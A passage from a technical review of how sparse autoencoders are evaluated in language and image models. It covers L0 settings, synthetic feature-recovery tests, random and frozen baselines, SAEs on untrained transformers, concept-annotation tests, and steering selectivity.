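In SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the score rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near this threshold also did best on a set of more than 100 probing tasks, in which a simple classifier predicts a concept from a few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse, since public ones commonly have an L0 below 100.

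The result is less certain for language models than for artificial data. All the artificial features were perpendicular, so the tests did not include superposition, in which even correct directions overlap. On Gemma, the lowest score was somewhere in a long, shallow region above an L0 of 200, so the researchers relied on the bend in the curve instead. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent. Success at probing shows that latents are useful for predicting concepts, but they may still not match the network's features.

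If the paper is right, a higher Gini coefficient can be a bad sign. In an SAE of this width whose active latents are equally strong, reducing L0 from 200 to 50 raises the coefficient from 0.994 to 0.998 but moves the SAE further from the correct features.

### A test with 3,200 known features

SAEs may fail to recover the underlying features even when L0 is set correctly. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs both the true L0 and the true number of features, and three of the four architectures still failed to find most of the features. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector from an average of 20 of them. Earlier synthetic tests typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions, a ratio that makes recovery easier and doesn't match the very wide SAEs that researchers train on language models.

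The four architectures were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent), and Matryoshka (which learns a series of nested codes). For each true feature, the researchers found the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with that feature (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones).

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity to it above 0.8. The paper attributes TopK's success to its stricter limit, which applies to every input and leaves training less room to find alternative codes.

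In a second, more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each of the four architectures explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

The distribution of feature frequencies helps explain how an SAE can miss over 90% of the features and still reconstruct well. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. TopK's result is therefore much better than it sounds for describing typical inputs, but it is still a serious failure for finding rare features, which may matter most to someone looking for unusual behavior.

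Recovery may also be harder in the test than in a real language model, because the test has fewer dimensions relative to the number needed. By the compressed-sensing condition $M>C\,K\log(N/K)$, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about $101\,C$ dimensions, and the test has 100. For an SAE with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B, the condition requires about $981\,C$ dimensions, and the model has 2,304. But a lack of dimensions can't explain the failures when all features were equally frequent, because TopK solved the same problem almost perfectly.

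The features in this test were independent. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated and an average of 34 are active. The table gives the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Architecture | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
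| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

TopK again performed best. Every architecture did better with an L0 well above the true L0 than with one below it, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

These experiments are the clearest evidence of how well the Gini coefficient indicates recovery. With 20 of 3,200 latents active on average, the average per-input coefficient is at least 0.994 for all four architectures. An SAE that finds three of the features meets this sparsity target as well as one that finds nearly all of them. These codes came from ordinary training, unlike the shuffled codes in the earlier argument.

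### Partly random SAEs on a real model

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs that had little chance of learning them would score worse on standard tests. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
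- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder patterns stay random. The SAE learns only its decoder and the thresholds at which latents activate.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

The soft-frozen baseline came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, most of one SAE's decoder directions had barely moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

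The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is the accuracy in a detection test of which passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. Probing measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment or language, and chance is also 0.5.

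Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes one fact without changing others. For example, an edit might copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". It succeeds if the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in, but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

No single baseline achieved all the figures in the abstract. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. The table lists the baselines' results separately for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

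| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

"Match" also overstates the results as a whole. Across two models, three layers and two architectures, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

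The baselines' randomness matters as much as their scores. A similarity of 0.8 allows each soft-frozen direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so its learned component can have a length of up to 0.6. This leaves substantial room to learn, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature being within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$, but their calculation covers only exact matches. A latent's direction can still turn partway towards a feature it can't match, and its unrestricted encoder can learn to detect that feature.

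The paper partly addresses this objection. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 limits the turn to 18 degrees, and the scores fall only modestly, to 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for editing. The frozen decoder can't turn at all and still scored 0.692 on probing. However, probing uses only the activations, which come from the trained encoder, so this score is weak evidence about whether random latents are meaningful.

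The frozen encoder, the strictest of the three tests of what makes a latent fire, did worse than the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Even so, its best latents predicted concepts better than chance. The researchers point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with any concept by luck.

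The editing results are informative for only one of the three layers. An edit that did nothing would score 0.5, because it would preserve everything else perfectly without changing the target. On the second Gemma layer and on Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52, so the similarity mostly shows that none of the SAEs was much use for editing there.

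TopK's advantage on artificial data did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were also competitive. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs, and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design. A per-input Gini coefficient would hardly help to distinguish the SAEs in the table, because they all have the same width and L0.

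### SAEs on randomly initialised models

A second kind of baseline trains the SAE as usual, but on a randomised language model, which has no learned features to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with $k=32$ on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models and several random versions, including the models before training and models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

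They scored 100 latents from each SAE with fuzzing, the auto-interpretability test based on marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of its token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the test can detect latents with no consistent relation to the text.

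The latents in the random models were interpretable, but many of them simply responded to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. Latents from random models tended to have low entropy at every layer. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. A latent that fires only on "the" is easy to explain, and its triviality does not lower its fuzzing score.

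The researchers suggest that the sparse structure comes from the text itself. Each word is rare, and a random network may simply pass this structure on. For a single layer without a nonlinearity, the reason is easy to see. If the input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The sparse list $z$ is the same even though the directions have changed, so we can train an SAE to recover it from the output as well as from the input.

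A random network might also create sparse structure itself. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network with a nonlinearity, an SAE could represent the outputs almost as sparsely as it could when the input data was built from sparse features. They leave open which explanation accounts for the results in language models.

A random model still carries information about which token it has received, so an SAE that finds token latents in it has found something real. This makes the experiment weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears, but the result does rule out using a high average interpretability score as evidence of learned features. The entropy measure, unlike the fuzzing score, did distinguish trained models from random ones, which suggests that better tests are possible.

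### Tests that separate trained codes from random ones

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports two such tests for image models. Both compare latents with human labels of the images. One dataset has bird photographs labelled with attributes such as a striped belly, and the other has everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

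The matching test picks the latent whose active images best match the images with a given label. One concept may be split among several latents, so a second version picks up to three. After choosing the best latent, it sets aside the labelled images that latent already covers and looks for another to cover the rest.

The other test checks whether the matched latents respond to the concept itself. The researchers used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute or object, for example the same bird with a solid or a spotted breast. They measured whether the change switched on the latents matched to the new attribute and switched off those matched to the old one. The final collection had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Some errors remain, since a blind check rejected about 11% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed.

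As a sanity check, the researchers compared trained SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations. Matching scores were clearly lower for both, and scores on the edited images fell almost to zero. Three existing measures did worse. One hardly changed, another did not separate trained from random codes on the bird images, and a third rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones.

This is evidence against the claim that evaluation can't distinguish trained codes from random ones, but it does not fully answer Korznikov and colleagues, because an untrained SAE is a much weaker baseline than one with a trained encoder or a partly trained decoder. Whether a soft-frozen SAE would also fail the edited-image test is unknown. The study also covers only image models.

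The two papers agree that width can inflate scores. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained SAEs matched the labels better as they got wider, so they subtracted the untrained score before comparing widths. After this correction, TopK SAEs on the bird images still matched the labels better as they grew from 128 to 2,048 latents. But their scores on the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply, so the wide SAEs did not match the labels better because they were responding to the attribute.

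Each of these TopK SAEs had 32 active latents, so the lower limit on the Gini coefficient rose from 0.75 at 128 latents to 0.984 at 2,048, while the response to the edited attributes got worse. The researchers recommend moderate widths.

### Known concepts in latents and raw activations

Besides random codes, SAEs can be compared with the network's own neurons, which they are supposed to improve on. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known. They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared several kinds of SAE with the raw activations.

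They trained classifiers to predict each property from the latents, then used how much each latent contributed to compute two scores. Disentanglement is high when a latent helps to predict only one property, and completeness is high when a property depends on only one latent.

SAE latents scored high on disentanglement, while raw activations did not. This supports the central claim for SAEs, that a latent is more likely than a neuron to stand for one concept. But completeness was low for every method. The classifiers' accuracy generally kept improving until they used about ten latents, so a single latent may not capture a concept's whole representation.

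The SAEs' advantage over neurons did not require a very sparse code. Only about half of the latents in this study's ReLU SAEs were zero, compared with more than 97% in the TopK SAEs, yet both kinds had high disentanglement. The Gini coefficient is at least as large as the share of zeros, so it was at least about 0.5 for the ReLU SAEs and above 0.97 for the TopK SAEs.

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether the latents could control the concepts separately. They set the latent most closely correlated with a concept to five times its maximum activation and measured the effect on every concept in the model's final layer. Selectivity is the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on unrelated ones. The table gives averages for SAEs trained on data with little correlation between the concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from the differences between pairs of activations,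 so their share of zeros is not strictly comparable with that of the others.

| SAE | Zeros, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Zeros, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 54.6% | 0.29 | 49.6% | 0.25 |
| TopK | 97.6% | 0.84 | 99.4% | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 99.1% | 0.29 | 91.5% | 0.37 |

All the averages are below 1, so the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect. Each total covers seven to nine unrelated values, such as past tense or negative sentiment, so a selectivity of 0.45 means a typical side effect was about a quarter to a third the size of the intended effect. Such a strong intervention may also exaggerate the problem.

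The latents did not seem to interfere with each other, since the effect of changing two at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The side effects came from single latents, each of which influenced several concepts even though its activation predicted only one. One possible reason is that the latents that detect a concept in the input are not the ones that control it in the output.

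Sparser codes did not always give better control. TopK was more selective than ReLU in both models, but on Pythia the sparse shift autoencoder had the most zeros of the three and was no more selective than the ReLU SAE.
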